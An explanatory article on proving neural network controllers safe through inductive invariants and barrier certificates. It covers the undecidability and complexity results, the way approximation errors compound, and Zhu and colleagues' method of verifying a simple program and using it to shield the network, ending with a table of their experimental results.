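# Verifying neural network controllers in infinite-state environments with inductive invariants

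## Policies, transition systems and inductive invariants

A neural network controller is a network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and computes the next action. Researchers have built such controllers for quadrotors, walking robots and spacecraft. Verifying a controller means proving that the controlled system never enters a state its designers have declared unsafe. Testing cannot prove this, because the states are real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them, and the system may run indefinitely. The usual proof uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave once inside. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to prove programs correct, and control theorists arrived at a closely related idea in a different way.

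### How a network becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for picking actions, by trial and error. At each step the learner sees the current state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) defines a policy as a map from states to probability distributions over actions, and the aim of training as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. When the policy is a neural network, training adjusts the network's weights. The training runs, called episodes or rollouts, are finite. After training, engineers often deploy a deterministic version of the policy, which gives one action for each state.

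Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a policy on a simulator that runs thousands of approaches in parallel. They imposed seventeen operational limits, including a cone-shaped approach corridor, and enforced them by ending a run early with a probability that depended on the size of the violation. The policy captured its target in 78.7% of episodes on average and broke the limits at a third of the rate of a conventional controller. The deployed controller is a single network of 75,273 parameters with no monitor alongside it. The lower violation rate is a good result, but rewards and penalties only make bad outcomes rarer, and nothing in the training procedure rules them out.

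### The closed loop as a transition system

The standard model for proving properties of a controlled system is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a rule that determines which states can follow each state. Safety proofs also require a set of unsafe states. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an inverted pendulum, whose state consists of its angle from upright and its angular velocity. The angle starts between −20 and 20 degrees, and the velocity between −20 and 20 degrees per second. A state is unsafe if the absolute value of either number is at least 90.

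The physical system under control is the plant. Physics describes the pendulum by a differential equation, which gives the rate of change f(s, a) of the state s under the action a. A digital controller acts only at fixed instants, so Zhu and colleagues replace the equation by steps of length t:

s′ = s + f(s, a) × t

Here s′ is the next state. This description covers only the plant, so the next state depends on an action that is not yet specified. If the policy π chooses the action, then a = π(s), and substituting π(s) for a removes the action from the description. The policy and plant now form a closed loop, in which the state determines the action and the action determines the next state. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2023) express this in logical terms by treating the action as a temporary variable, which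 leaves only the plant's state variables.

A state may also have several possible successors, because wind pushes the pendulum and the model allows for every push up to some size. A run (or trajectory) is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the rule at each step. The reachable set contains every state that occurs on some run, and the system is safe if no reachable state is unsafe. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, call this robust safety when it must hold for every possible sequence of disturbances, as it does here.

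This definition has no time limit. Many existing tools compute which states the system can reach after one step, after two, and so on. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), such tools can typically handle only finite horizons, rarely beyond a few hundred steps. For a controller that acts fifty times a second, that is several seconds of operation.

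### Three conditions and a short proof

An inductive invariant gets rid of the time limit by never following a run at all. It is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

- **Initial:** every initial state is in I.
- **Safe:** no unsafe state is in I.
- **Inductive:** if s is in I and s′ can follow s, then s′ is in I.

These conditions suffice for safety. In any run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the state s₀ is in I by the initial condition, and if sₖ is in I, then so is sₖ₊₁ by the inductive condition. By induction, every state of the run is in I, so by the safe condition none of them is unsafe.

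The proof is appealing because it is almost trivial. All three conditions concern single states or single steps, yet the conclusion covers all time. The proof also doesn't require knowing the reachable set, because the set I only has to contain it and may be much larger.

Every safe system has an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states, because its reachable set is one. The reachable set contains the initial states, contains no unsafe state if the system is safe, and contains every state that follows a reachable state. When the method fails on a safe system, it is therefore because people or programs cannot find an invariant or cannot check the one they have found. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, note that automatically finding a suitable invariant is typically undecidable.

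### A system with two variables

The inductive condition is the one that causes trouble, and a small example shows why. Let the state be a pair (x, y), and let the plant follow the rule

x′ = y,  y′ = x + u

where u is the action. The policy is a tiny neural network with two hidden neurons. Each applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero:

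u = −1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(−x)

Only the first term is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative, and in both cases u = −1.5x. The closed loop is therefore x′ = y, y′ = −0.5x. The system can start anywhere with |x| and |y| at most 0.5, and a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1.

This system is safe. After two steps the state (x, y) becomes (−0.5x, −0.5y), so every run shrinks towards zero, and |x| never exceeds 0.5. The statement "|x| is at most 1" is therefore true of every reachable state and excludes every unsafe state, which makes it a natural candidate for the invariant.

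The candidate set |x| ≤ 1 is not inductive. It contains the state x = 0, y = 5, but one step later x is 5, which is outside the set. No run visits (0, 5), but the inductive condition must hold for every state in the candidate set, and this set allows any value of y.

We can fix this by strengthening the invariant to bound y as well. Let I be the square in which |x| and |y| are both at most 1. If (x, y) is in the square, then |x′| = |y| ≤ 1 and |y′| = 0.5|x| ≤ 0.5, so the next state is in the square too. The square also contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, which completes the proof. The safety requirement does not bound y, but the invariant has to, because the next value of x depends on the current value of y.

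Zhou and Tripakis therefore distinguish invariants from inductive invariants. An invariant is any statement true of all reachable states. An inductive invariant must also satisfy a second condition, that if it holds in any state, it holds one step later. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, observe that a property of all reachable states is often not inductive, and that the typical solution is to strengthen it by adding further properties. One can see what to add when there are two variables, but usually not when there are twenty and a network of realistic size in the loop.

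### From program proofs to barrier certificates

The problem first arose in programming, where a loop may run any number of times on any of infinitely many inputs and the programmer wants to know that the result is right. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required that if the proposition on the way into a command holds, so does the one on the way out. If the first proposition holds when the program starts, then by induction on the number of commands executed, each later proposition holds whenever execution reaches it. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) recounts that Floyd traced the idea to Perlis and Gorn.

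Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), carried the method over from flowcharts to program text. His example is division by repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder to the dividend and the quotient to 0, then repeatedly subtracts the divisor from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient. Throughout,

dividend = remainder + divisor × quotient

because each pass takes one divisor out of the first term and puts it back in the second. One line of algebra covers every input and every number of passes. Hoare was careful to add that his rules do not prove that the loop ever stops. Inductive invariants for controllers have the same limit: they show that the pendulum does not fall, and have nothing to offer on whether it gets anywhere.

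Control theory developed its own version of the inductive invariant. Ames, Coogan and colleagues, in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), trace the study of sets that a system cannot leave to Nagumo's work in the 1940s, and note that others rediscovered his theorem several times. Prajna and Jadbabaie made one such rediscovery in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), which gave the field its present vocabulary. They proposed to prove safety with a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe region from every run that starts in the initial set.

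Why use a function when a set would do? Mostly because there are good tools for finding functions. One fixes a template, say all polynomials of degree four, and leaves it to an optimisation program to find the coefficients. In the discrete-time form that Zhu and colleagues use, the function E has to satisfy:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every transition from s to s′.

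E is at or below zero at the start of every run and never rises, so no run reaches a state where E is positive. The set of states with E ≤ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant. For the two-variable system, E = x² + 2y² − 1 works. It is positive wherever |x| exceeds 1, and on the initial states it is at most 0.25 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.25. One step turns x² + 2y² into y² + 2(0.25x²), which is half its previous value, so E does not rise. This invariant is an ellipse, while the earlier one was a square. A safe system generally has many inductive invariants, and any one of them is enough to prove safety.

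### A condition stronger than necessary

The proof only needs E to stay at or below zero once it is there, which is weaker than requiring that E never rise. Alavi and colleagues state their condition in this weaker form, requiring that if E is below the threshold now, it is below the threshold at the next step.

If E can be any function, the difference does not matter, because for any inductive invariant, the function that is 0 inside it and 1 outside never rises. In practice, the search is limited to a template, and the difference can then decide whether a proof exists. For instance, suppose the example is disturbed at every step by some d between −0.2 and 0.2, so that y′ = −0.5x + d. The ellipse is still an inductive invariant, since from any state with E ≤ 0, the next value of E is at most −0.02. But no polynomial can meet the stronger condition that E never rises and still separate one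 state from another. With suitable disturbances, the state can move from the origin to any point of the square where |x| and |y| are at most 0.2 in two steps, and return in two more. A function that never rises along these steps must be constant on the square, and a polynomial that is constant on a square is constant everywhere.

Prajna and Jadbabaie justify the stronger condition by noting that the functions that satisfy it form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate. Convex optimisation can search such a set directly, though Prajna and Jadbabaie acknowledge that the test is more conservative. Intermediate conditions also exist, such as k-induction. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) uses it to let the function rise a little from step to step, provided that it does not rise over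 any window of k steps.

Weakening the condition can let an unsafe system pass. For systems that move continuously, Prajna and Jadbabaie's less restrictive 2004 theorem checks the rate of change of the function B only at states where B is zero. For tests of this kind, Ames and colleagues also require the gradient of the function to be nonzero at those states, a condition the 2004 theorem does not state. To see why it is needed, let x increase at the constant rate 1 from an initial value of −1, let x ≥ 1 be unsafe, and take B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe states. It is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change is also zero. All the theorem's conditions therefore hold, but the system still reaches the unsafe set. In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough even with the gradient condition, because a step can cross the boundary without landing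 on it.

### Forward-invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

A forward-invariant set, which is easy to confuse with an inductive invariant, is a set that no run leaves once inside. It satisfies the inductive condition but need not contain the initial states or exclude the unsafe ones. In the undisturbed example, x² + 2y² halves at every step, so the region where it is at most 4 is forward-invariant. This region cannot prove safety because it contains the unsafe state (2, 0). The region where x² + 2y² is at most 0.01 is also forward-invariant, but it leaves out most of the initial states. For safety, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) requires a forward-invariant set that contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones.

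A Lyapunov function is a kind of generalised energy. It is zero at the point where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every run, which proves that the system settles. For the undisturbed example, V = x² + 2y² is a Lyapunov function. Dawson and colleagues point out that every region of the form "V is at most c" is then forward-invariant, so a Lyapunov function gives a family of candidate invariants. To prove safety, one still has to find a c for which the region contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones. Here V reaches 0.75 on the initial states and exceeds 1 on all the unsafe ones, so any c from 0.75 to 1 works. If the initial square had been twice as wide, V would have reached 3 on it and no c would have worked, although the square with |x| and |y| at most 1 would still have proved the system safe.

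Neither settling nor safety implies the other. When started from (0, 5), the undisturbed system comes to rest at the origin, but on the way it passes through x = 5, which is unsafe. The disturbed system is pushed at every step and may never come to rest, but it always stays safe when started from one of its initial states.

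## Why infinitely many states make verification hard

The proof for the two-variable system took a few lines because the right set was easy to see. Realistic controllers are harder to verify for four reasons. There are too many states to check one at a time. No algorithm can decide safety in every case. Analysing even a single pass through a ReLU network can take exponential time. Computed bounds on the state also loosen from one step to the next.

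### Too many cells

Dividing the state space into finitely many cells makes the number of cases finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 cells. A quadrotor model with twelve variables needs 10²⁴, which would take a computer about 30 million years at a billion cells per second. A proof must also bound where all the states in each cell can go. Testing one state per cell is not enough, because another state in the same cell may lead somewhere else.

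The proof for the square covered infinitely many states with two lines of algebra, so having infinitely many states does not by itself make verification hard. Software can do something similar by describing a whole region with a few linear inequalities. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) does this for a pendulum with a ReLU controller. It writes the initial states, the network and an approximate plant model as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and uses a solver to check whether any initial state leads to a target state in exactly n steps. The constraints need one copy of the system per step, and solving time rose from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight steps, which cover 0.4 seconds of pendulum motion.

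To cover all time, verification would have to continue until a step adds no new states. Akintunde and colleagues note that this may never happen.

### No algorithm decides every case

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance correctly in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) build a controller that runs programs, and so prove that safety is undecidable.

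A two-counter machine stores two whole numbers. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero, which is enough to make halting undecidable. A neural network control system can simulate this machine. The system's state consists of the current line number and the two counters. A ReLU network takes these as input and computes their values after one instruction, and the plant copies the network's output into the state. If reaching the STOP line counts as unsafe, the system is safe exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction needs only six hidden layers, integer weights and one initial state, with no disturbances.

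The counters in this construction can grow without limit, unlike physical quantities. Confining the state to a bounded region doesn't help, because a real number can store unlimited information in its digits. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) uses this to simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Its networks are recurrent, so the neurons' outputs become inputs at the next step, and every output lies between 0 and 1. The network stores a stack of bits as a base-4 fraction, using the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. A one on top of a zero is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 removes the top bit and leaves 1/4, which is the stack holding just the zero. Two such stacks replace the machine's memory tape, and 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine. No algorithm can therefore decide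 whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0.

A real digital controller stores finitely many digits, so its own arithmetic has finitely many states and verification becomes decidable in principle. But two 64-bit numbers already have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to check one by one.

Systems with very few variables can have the same computing power. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so with a linear plant the closed loop is a piecewise-linear map. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that repeating a piecewise-linear map can perform universal computation with only two variables, while one variable requires more complex maps. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proved undecidability for neural controllers specifically.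 The result holds without any randomness in the plant, and even if either the controller or the plant is linear, though not if both are. In one version of the proof, the network outputs a constant and the plant does all the computing, while in the other the network computes and the plant copies.

Related results concern whether a system settles. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, proved that basic questions about stability and controllability are undecidable or NP-hard for several simple classes of nonlinear system. In one class, the system follows one linear rule on one side of a boundary and a different linear rule on the other. The two-neuron policy in the earlier example would produce such a system if its two weights differed. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000), in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise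 affine dynamical systems*, showed that for piecewise-affine maps (linear pieces plus constants) in two or more variables, no algorithm can decide whether every run converges to zero.

It may still be possible to verify a particular trained controller. The constructions use networks designed to run programs, and a network trained to balance a pendulum may be much easier to handle. For a class of plants that includes piecewise-linear ones, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a computer can find any safety violation by checking one step, then two, and so on, but this search never ends if the system is safe.

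A fixed time limit makes the problem decidable for piecewise-linear systems, but not for all plants. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that when the plant is nonlinear, safety is undecidable even over a fixed period, whatever the controller. Tools for nonlinear plants therefore use approximations.

### One pass through the network

A network is difficult to analyse even without a plant or a second step. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether, given linear constraints on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, any permitted input produces a permitted output. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but every known algorithm for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

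The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either active or inactive, depending on the sign of its input. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and checking a property is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues worked with networks of 300 ReLUs from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks, because it could ignore most of the ReLUs during the search.

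*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. To show that solutions are easy to check, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not show that a suitable input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and solve the resulting linear program, which has a short solution if it has any. The NP-hardness half of the original proof encoded a logic puzzle in a network, but some real-valued inputs satisfied the constraints without corresponding to any solution of the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange fixed the encoding and also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

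Checking the inductive condition is a problem of the same kind. It requires determining whether any state inside the candidate set has a successor outside it. If the plant is piecewise-linear and flat faces bound the set, this check involves one pass through the network and is NP-hard in general.

### Errors that compound

Applying the closed loop to the set of states that the system can occupy at step t gives the set it can occupy at step t + 1. *Reach-SDP* (2020) defines reachable sets by this recursion. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools replace each one with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the exact one. But the next step then starts from the larger set, including states that the system cannot reach.

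Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the initial set is the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1. One step turns the square into a diamond whose corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest upright box around the diamond is the square where |x| and |y| are at most √2, which is √2 times as wide as the original. Each further rotation and enclosure widens the box by the same factor, so after 20 steps it is (√2)²⁰ = 1,024 times as wide as the original. The true set has not grown, because 20 rotations of 45 degrees make two and a half turns, which map the square onto itself.

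If states with |x| above 2 are unsafe, the boxes produce a false alarm at the third step, when they reach 2.83, even though |x| never exceeds 1.41 in any run. The example is artificial, but the state of any oscillating system, such as a swinging pendulum, also circles in its state space.

A second kind of error arises when a tool does not track how the action depends on the state. In the two-variable system, y′ = x + u and the network gives u = −1.5x, so y′ = −0.5x. Suppose a tool bounds u separately and then adds the bounds on x and u. For |x| at most 0.5, it calculates that |u| is at most 0.75, which gives a bound of 1.25 on |y′|, when the true limit is 0.25. One step later y becomes x, and the tool reports a possible x of 1.25, which is unsafe, even though the actual system shrinks towards zero.

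Tools can reduce both errors by cutting each box into smaller ones and following them separately, but this brings back the exponential growth of the grid. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the over-approximation of a representative method of this type becomes looser as the time horizon grows. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) found that approximation errors prevented the leading closed-loop tools from giving guarantees for unlimited time.

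### Safe decisions and unsafe runs

Analysing the network by itself avoids accumulated error because the analysis covers only one step. The ACAS Xu proofs are of this type. For instance, Katz and colleagues proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. That result is useful, but it covers a single piece of advice and doesn't show that an aircraft following a sequence of such advice avoids a collision.

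Suppose a car's designers have proved that its neural network always brakes as hard as possible within 10 metres of an obstacle. If the car reaches the 10-metre mark at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. It crashes even though every decision inside the 10-metre zone was correct. The network should have started braking earlier, at a distance where the proved property placed no requirement on it.

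Robustness checks prove that small changes to the input, such as sensor noise, do not change the network's decision much. But Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust in this sense at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

A property of single decisions can prove the loop safe, but only if it takes the plant into account. The car can still stop in time if v² is at most 16d, where v is its speed and d its distance from the obstacle. If the network's action in every such state leads to another such state, and the car starts in one, it never crashes. The set of these states is an inductive invariant, and the requirement that the network's actions keep the car in the set is its inductive condition. Teuber and colleagues start from a control rule that others have proved safe and check that in every state of its invariant the network picks an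 action the rule allows. For a car following another, the guarantee holds for a trip of any length.

### What an invariant changes

Checking one step instead of a whole run keeps the problem small. For a network with 300 ReLUs, checking twenty steps by copying the system involves 6,000 ReLUs, while checking the inductive condition involves 300. Jacoby and colleagues achieved a similar reduction for recurrent networks. The earlier method copied the network once for each time step. Theirs uses an invariant to bound the network's memory, so it needs only one copy, with one extra input for the time. It was orders of magnitude faster on speaker-recognition benchmarks.

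An inductive invariant also stops approximation errors from compounding, although they can still make the check of a single step fail. In the two-variable system, a tool that bounds x and u separately over the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1 finds only that |y′| is at most 2.5, so it fails to prove that the square is inductive. The proof succeeds if the tool cuts the square into four strips, each 0.5 wide in x. On the strip where x is between 0.5 and 1, for example, u is between −1.5 and −0.75, so y′ is between −1 and 0.25. The other three strips also give values between −1 and 1, so the four checks together prove that a run starting in the square never leaves it.

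We still have to find an inductive invariant, and the shape we choose for the set can make this impossible. No box is an inductive invariant for the rotating system. Rotation preserves area, so a box that is mapped into itself must be mapped exactly onto itself, but a box rotated by 45 degrees does not coincide with the original. The disc of radius √2 is an inductive invariant, and so is the regular octagon with its corners on the edge of that disc. Both contain the initial square and exclude every state with |x| above 2.

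More complicated shapes help with particular systems but cannot work for all of them. Suppose every safe system with a ReLU controller and a piecewise-linear plant had an inductive invariant made of finitely many polygons, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with rational coordinates. One program could list all such sets and test each, while another searched for violations one step at a time. One of the two would always succeed, so safety would be decidable. Safety is undecidable for these systems, so some safe ones have no invariant of this form. The same argument applies to any family of sets that a computer can list and check, including those defined by polynomials with rational coefficients. The safe systems with no invariant in the family still have inductive invariants outside it, such as their reachable sets.

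## First position: verify a simple program and use it to guard the network

Proving a neural policy safe means analysing the network, which is hard even for a single forward pass. Zhu and colleagues instead verify a short program that can control the same plant. Their tool searches for this program and for an inductive invariant of the closed loop that the program and the plant form. The network controls the plant as long as its actions keep the state inside that invariant. When an action would take the state outside, the program's action replaces it. Researchers call this kind of runtime monitor a shield.

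The approach assumes that a policy needs less expressive power to be safe than to perform well. Zhu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and test it on examples. They cite experiments in which a linear policy could make a robot stand up but could not learn to make it walk efficiently, while a well-trained network could. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also seems to limit how far anyone can trust them. If the hypothesis holds, a shield gets around this difficulty, because engineers can keep the complex policy and verify only the simple one.

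The braking car shows why a poor controller can still be a good guard. A program that always brakes at 8 metres per second squared is useless for driving, but it has an inductive invariant, the set of states where v² is at most 16d. Suppose the network holds the car at 30 metres per second and the shield checks its action every 0.1 seconds. The car travels 3 metres between checks, so the shield accepts the network's action as long as 30² is at most 16(d − 3), which is true down to a distance of 59.25 metres. After that the program brakes, and the car stops within 56.25 metres. The shield prevents the crash that would occur if the network braked only in the last 10 metres, while otherwise leaving the network in control.

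### Imitating the network

The user gives the tool a sketch, which is a program with some numbers left blank. In all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the sketch makes the action a linear function of the state variables, plus a constant. The tool fills in the blanks, here written θ, by random search.

The search starts with every number in θ at zero. In each round it draws a random direction δ and simulates two programs, one with θ moved slightly along δ and one with θ moved the same distance the other way. It scores both and then moves θ towards the better one, by an amount that depends on the difference between the scores:

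θ ← θ + α × [score(θ + νδ) − score(θ − νδ)] / ν × δ

Here ν is the size of the trial move and α is a learning rate. At each simulated state, a program loses points in proportion to the distance between its action and the network's. At an unsafe state it loses a large fixed amount instead. For the pendulum, the search found the program

action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

If the pendulum leans to the right and is moving to the right, both terms push it back to the left.

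The search only queries the network for actions, so it works for any architecture. Imitating a network can also succeed where training the linear program directly fails. Zhu and colleagues tried both on a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe linear program, despite much tuning, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one. This single example does not show that direct training generally fails. A program that resembles the network should also override it less often.

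The penalty for unsafe states steers the search away from programs that fail in simulation, but it cannot prove that the resulting program is safe, because the search tests only a finite number of runs, each of finite length.

### Finding a barrier with sums of squares

The proof uses a barrier certificate E, which must be positive on the unsafe states and at or below zero on the initial states, and must never increase along a transition. Zhu and colleagues let E be any polynomial up to a chosen degree, usually four, and use a solver to search for its coefficients. With two state variables, a polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients.

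If the plant model is polynomial and the program is linear, the next state s′ is a polynomial in the current state s, and so is E(s) − E(s′). Each of the three conditions then requires a polynomial to be non-negative or positive on some set. Replacing the network makes this possible, because s′ would not be a polynomial with a ReLU network in the loop.

Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is itself hard in general, so the solver uses a stronger condition that is easier to check. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals q₁² + q₂² + … for some polynomials q₁, q₂ and so on. A sum of squares obviously cannot be negative. The two-variable example, with E = x² + 2y² − 1, shows how this proves all three conditions. The drop in E over one step is

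E(s) − E(s′) = (x² + 2y²) − (y² + 0.5x²) = 0.5x² + y²

which is a sum of squares, so E never rises. On the unsafe states, x² − 1 is positive, and

E = (x² − 1) + 2y²

adds a square to it, so E is positive there too. On the initial states, 0.25 − x² and 0.25 − y² are both at least zero. Since

−E = 0.25 + (0.25 − x²) + 2(0.25 − y²)

E is at most −0.25 there.

In this example we knew E and could find the squares by hand, but the solver has to find both at once. It writes each polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as 1, x, y and xy, and Q is a symmetric matrix of unknown numbers. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some Q that gives that polynomial has no negative eigenvalues. The solver therefore looks for coefficients of E and entries of Q that satisfy linear equations and this eigenvalue condition, which is a convex problem that standard solvers handle well.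 The problem is convex only because the tool has already fixed the program. If θ were also unknown, the equations would contain products of unknowns.

The method can miss valid certificates. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. A valid certificate may also have a higher degree than the user allowed. The program may therefore still be safe when the solver finds no certificate.

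### Covering the initial states piece by piece

Often no single linear program comes with a proof for all the initial states. Zhu and colleagues then combine several programs by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a loop that proposes a candidate, checks it and uses each failure to choose the next candidate. Their version works as follows:

1. Pick an initial state that no stored invariant covers.
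2. Draw a box around it that is large enough to contain the whole initial set, and search for a program that imitates the network from the initial states in the box.
3. Look for a barrier certificate for this program. If the solver finds none, halve the size of the box and go back to step 2.
4. If the solver finds one, store the program with its invariant. Stop if the stored invariants cover every initial state, and otherwise go back to step 1.

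An SMT solver, which decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, checks whether any initial state remains uncovered. A counterexample here is only an initial state without a proof, whereas in most uses of CEGIS it is an input on which the candidate fails. The difference arises because a failed search for a certificate does not show that a run is unsafe.

The result is a list of programs P₁, P₂, … with invariants φ₁, φ₂, …, which the tool joins into one program. The joint program uses the first Pᵢ in the list whose invariant φᵢ contains the current state.

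The union of the invariants is an inductive invariant of this joint program. It contains every initial state, because the loop stops only once all of them are covered, and no unsafe state, because none of the invariants contains one. It is also closed under the joint program. If φᵢ is the first invariant on the list that contains the current state, the joint program uses Pᵢ. Since φᵢ is closed under Pᵢ, the next state is in φᵢ and therefore in the union. If the next state is also in an earlier invariant, the joint program switches to that invariant's program. It never switches to a later one, so with n programs it switches at most n − 1 times in any run.

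Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may never stop. The boxes could shrink forever around one state, and there is no limit on how many the loop may need. If a tiny box still gives no proof, the network may fail from that state, or linear programs and low-degree polynomials may be too limited, and the loop cannot distinguish between these causes. In their main experiment, the loop finished on all 15 systems, taking between 41 and 1,217 seconds on each and never needing more than four programs.

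### The Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop on the Duffing oscillator, which resembles a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y follow

ẋ = y,  ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

where a dot denotes a rate of change and a is the control action. The initial states have |x| at most 2.5 and |y| at most 2. A state is unsafe if |x| or |y| exceeds 5.

The loop first picks the initial state (−0.46, −0.36). After shrinking the box around it, the loop finds the program P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant φ₁, the set of states where the following polynomial is at most zero:

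E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

This invariant covers more initial states than the box did, but it does not cover all of them. At the initial state (2.249, 2), E₁ is about +1129, so this state lies well outside φ₁ and becomes the next counterexample. Starting from it, the loop finds the program P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant φ₂ is the set of states where the following polynomial is at most zero:

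E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164, so φ₂ covers the state. The two invariants together cover the initial set, and the loop stops.

Both programs are necessary because E₁ is negative and E₂ is positive at the two corners of the initial set where x = −2.5, and the signs are reversed at the two corners where x = 2.5. The fit is tight in places. With these rounded coefficients, E₁ is only about −1 at the corner (−2.5, −2), although its constant term is −680.

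### The shield rule

The shield uses the joint program P and the union φ of the invariants. At each step, it uses the plant model to predict the state that would follow the network's action. If that state is in φ, the shield allows the network's action; otherwise it applies P's action.

Suppose the current state is in φ and the model is exact. If the shield accepts the network's action, the next state is in φ because the shield has checked that it is. If the shield applies P's action, the next state is in φ because φ is inductive under P. Therefore φ is an inductive invariant of the guarded system, and the system is safe for all time.

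This argument requires no assumptions about the network. Even if the network output random numbers, the system would still be safe, although it would not do anything useful. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without a new proof.

### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables. They simulated 1,000 runs of each, with 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds per run. On seven of the systems, the bare network never failed and the shield never intervened. On the other eight, the bare networks failed in 805 runs in total, with up to 371 failures on a single system, and the shielded networks never failed. The table shows their results for these eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

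| System | Variables | Failed runs, bare network | Shield interventions | Added running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
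| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| 4-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
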